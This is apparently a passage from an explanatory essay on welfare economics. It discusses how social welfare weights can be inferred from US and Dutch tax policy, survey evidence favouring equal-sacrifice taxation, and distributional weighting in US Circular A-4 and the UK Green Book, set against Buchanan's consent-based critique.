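A welfarist can reply that a standard may be valid even if officials fail to meet it. A judge who takes bribes does not discredit the law, and we need the law to explain what he did wrong. Similarly, someone who complains that the tariff does more harm than good is already weighing gains against losses.

Self-interested officials are also a problem for Buchanan's own standard. A minister who would build the road in return for a donation has little reason to seek Cal's consent, or to obey a constitution that requires it. Buchanan hoped that well-designed rules would restrain such officials, and a welfarist can hope for the same.

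A welfarist can include officials' motives in the calculation. Suppose a new power would raise total welfare by 10 if officials used it well and lower it by 30 if they used it badly. A welfarist would grant the power only if the chance of good use were above 75 per cent. A utilitarian who distrusts politicians might therefore support a balanced-budget rule or a two-thirds majority for new taxes. They would have learned from Buchanan about politics while still aiming to maximise the sum of utilities. His claim about authority is harder for them to accommodate, because it concerns who may decide, regardless of how well they would do it.

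Another danger in practice is that anyone free to choose the welfare weights can defend almost any tax as the one that maximises social welfare. Economists use this as a research method, working backwards from actual taxes to the weights that would justify them.

### Reading weights from the tax code

In the earlier example, a tax rate of 50 per cent was best when *e*, the response of incomes to tax, was 0.4 and *g*, the income-weighted average of the welfare weights, was 0.6. An economist who saw the rate and knew *e* could work out *g*. If *e* were 0.2, the same rate would imply that *g* was 0.8. The economist could not work out each person's weight from the rate alone, because weights of 0.4, 0.8 and 1.8 for Ann, Ben and Cal and weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 2 both give a *g* of 0.6. Real tax systems have different marginal rates at different incomes, and researchers use these to estimate a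 weight for each income group.

Lockwood and Weinzierl (2016), in *Positive and Normative Judgments Implicit in U.S. Tax Policy*, did this for US federal income tax from 1979 to 2010. They used official figures for eight income groups and assumed that *e* was 0.3. On a scale where the average weight is 1, the top 1 per cent of earners had weights above 0.6 in 1990, 2000 and 2010. If utility were the logarithm of income, an extra dollar for the average member of that group in 2007 would have counted only 3.9 per cent as much as one for the median family. The weights were also nearly equal across the bottom four fifths of earners, whereas with log utility a dollar should count three times as much at $20,000 as at $60,000.

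Lockwood and Weinzierl conclude that at least one of three common assumptions must be wrong:

- Tax policy reflects what the public values.
- The public's beliefs about how people respond to taxes are close to economists' estimates.
- The public gives very little weight to extra income for the richest.

The first and third could both be true if people believed that *e* was at least 1.0, but the best estimates put it between 0.12 and 0.40. Gallup polls from 1992 to 2014 cast doubt on the first, because a substantial majority said upper-income people paid too little tax. Lockwood and Weinzierl then asked 200 people online the same question, dividing them into four groups. The share who thought the rich paid too little was much lower among those who first saw how much federal income tax each income group was paying. The groups were small, and the researchers consider the evidence inconclusive.

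The inferred weights also depend on the year chosen. A reform in 1986 cut the top rate from 50 to 28 per cent, and the inferred weight on top earners jumped. With the 2010 weights, Americans should have been willing to give up 4.3 per cent of the growth of the previous three decades to have it spread equally, and with the 1980 weights, three times as much.

Jacobs, Jongen and Zoutman (2017), in *Revealed social preferences of Dutch political parties*, applied the method to election programmes. Before each Dutch election, the main parties voluntarily give detailed tax plans to an official forecasting bureau, which publishes their likely effects. Jacobs and his colleagues inferred weights from the 2002 plans of four parties, from the socialists to the conservative-liberals. The left-wing parties gave somewhat more weight to the poor and less to the rich, but the differences were small, and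 all four parties stayed close to the weights implied by the existing tax system. Every party gave more weight to people in the middle than to the poor. The weights on the rich were close to zero and, in the main calculation, slightly negative.

### Weights that nobody chose

These weights do not show that a government was maximising anything, because the calculation yields weights for almost any tax system, however it came about. Suppose one party wants a rate of 33 per cent, another wants 67, and they settle on 50. With *e* at 0.4, the parties' values of *g* are 0.8 and 0.2, while the compromise implies 0.6. Neither party holds that value, and it is not the average of the two. An economist who saw only the 50 per cent rate could not tell whether it came from a bargain or from the considered choice of a single planner.

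Lockwood and Weinzierl call their weights "implicit", meaning the weights that would have led to the actual taxes if one policy-maker had held them and been free to choose. Jacobs and colleagues prefer "political weights", because parties also design taxes to win votes and to improve their position in coalition talks. They think the high weights on people with middle incomes fit theories in which middle-income voters decide elections.

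A set of weights that fits one tax schedule is not enough to show that a government was maximising. Researchers could also test whether the weights inferred from income tax predict its decisions on roads or hospitals, and whether they stay the same when nobody's values have changed. The American jump after 1986 is some evidence against maximisation, although the old tax code may have served stable values badly. Negative weights are stronger evidence, because a government with such weights would take money from the rich even if nobody else gained, which no function that respects the Pareto principle allows. But the negative Dutch weights disappear if high earners respond less to taxes than the researchers assumed.

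### What people think is a fair tax

A government might still adopt a utilitarian function if its citizens wanted one, but Weinzierl's *The Promise of Positive Optimal Taxation* reports survey evidence that most people do not. Most respondents rejected utilitarianism's implications for several prominent features of tax policy and preferred taxes based at least partly on equal sacrifice, the principle that taxes should reduce everyone's utility by the same amount.

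Suppose the government needs 150 from Ann, Ben and Cal, who earn 1,000, 400 and 100. Utility is the logarithm of income, and taxes do not change how much people earn. Under equal sacrifice, each pays 10 per cent and loses 0.105 in utility, for a total loss of 0.316. A utilitarian would take all 150 from Ann, because she would still be the richest of the three and the total loss would be only 0.163. People who prefer the equal-sacrifice tax care about how the loss is shared as well as how large it is.

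Stefanie Stantcheva surveyed Americans about how they reason about income and estate taxes, and published the results in 2021. Their support depended mostly on what they thought was fair, whether they saw benefits in redistribution, and how they viewed the government, and less on concern about economic efficiency. A utilitarian also cares about redistribution, but only for its effect on total utility, and gives fairness no separate weight.

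The surveys are a problem mainly for economists who say that their welfare weights express society's values. They do not refute utilitarianism, since most people could be wrong about what makes a tax just. Weinzierl's solution is to combine the utilitarian and equal-sacrifice criteria in one objective. Buchanan would have asked who decides on the mixture, and he would not have accepted a survey as a substitute for consent, because the minority has not agreed to anything.

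### Weights in official appraisal

Governments come closest to using a social welfare function openly in their rules for cost-benefit analysis. In the United States, Circular A-4, which dates from 2003, sets out how federal agencies should assess the effects of regulations. The Biden administration issued a new version on 9 November 2023. According to *Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation* (2025), this version let agencies weight costs and benefits by the marginal utility of income, so that a dollar would count for more if it went to a poorer person.

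Some economists objected, including Blomquist, who argued in *Advice on Guidance* that agencies should base their main estimates on ordinary market values and show separately how different groups fare, so that decision-makers could weigh the two themselves. This keeps the ethical judgement visible, although an unweighted total also depends on one.

According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (2023), the new circular applied to proposed rules from March 2024 and to most other final rules only from January 2025, when the presidency was about to change hands. Dudley (2025), in *Ensuring Durability and Objectivity in Regulatory Analysis*, records that the government rescinded it in February 2025. Agencies went back to the 2003 version, which asks them to describe effects on different groups separately. A welfarist can see this as one administration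 dropping a good method, but Buchanan would have seen it as confirmation that whoever holds office picks the function.

The British government has moved the other way. HM Treasury's *The Green Book (2026)*, which departments must follow when they propose significant public spending, took its current form in February 2026. It allows analysts to multiply a group's gains and losses by

(national median income ÷ the group's median income)^1.3,

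with incomes adjusted for household size. Civil Service World's *Shorter, better, fairer, stronger* welcomed it as giving a stronger steer towards such weights than before. If Ann, Ben and Cal each stand for a group and Ben's income is the national median, Ann's weight is 0.30, Ben's is 1 and Cal's is 6.06.

| | Unweighted total | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|
| Road | +50 | −194 |
| Transfer | −40 | +333 |

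The exponent of 1.3 comes from a review of international evidence on how quickly the value of extra income falls as people get richer. Any exponent above about 0.41 would give the same result, a negative weighted total for the road and a positive one for the transfer. The Treasury requires analysts to show both columns, so a minister who prefers the road can see what the weights imply.

But the Treasury does not tell ministers to choose the policy with the highest total. It defines value for money as a "balanced judgement" that also covers risk, the cost to the public finances, and effects that analysts cannot express in money. A project may therefore pass even if its measured benefits are less than its costs. Ministers set the objectives, and analysts compare ways of meeting them. Analysts must drop any option that fails to meet the objectives, however much good it would do. They also may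 not use the totals to compare projects with different objectives, which a government would have to do to maximise social welfare.

The Treasury has not always used the same utility curve, either. Its *Green Book supplementary guidance* on discounting, which covers how to compare costs and benefits across years, assumed an exponent of 1.0 instead of 1.3. The Treasury has since reviewed the discount rate in its *Green Book Discount Rate Review 2026*. Leaving aside the other reasons for discounting, an extra pound for someone twice as rich as today's median counts as 41p under the 1.3 exponent if that person is alive today, and as 50p under the 1.0 exponent if everyone has become that rich in the future.
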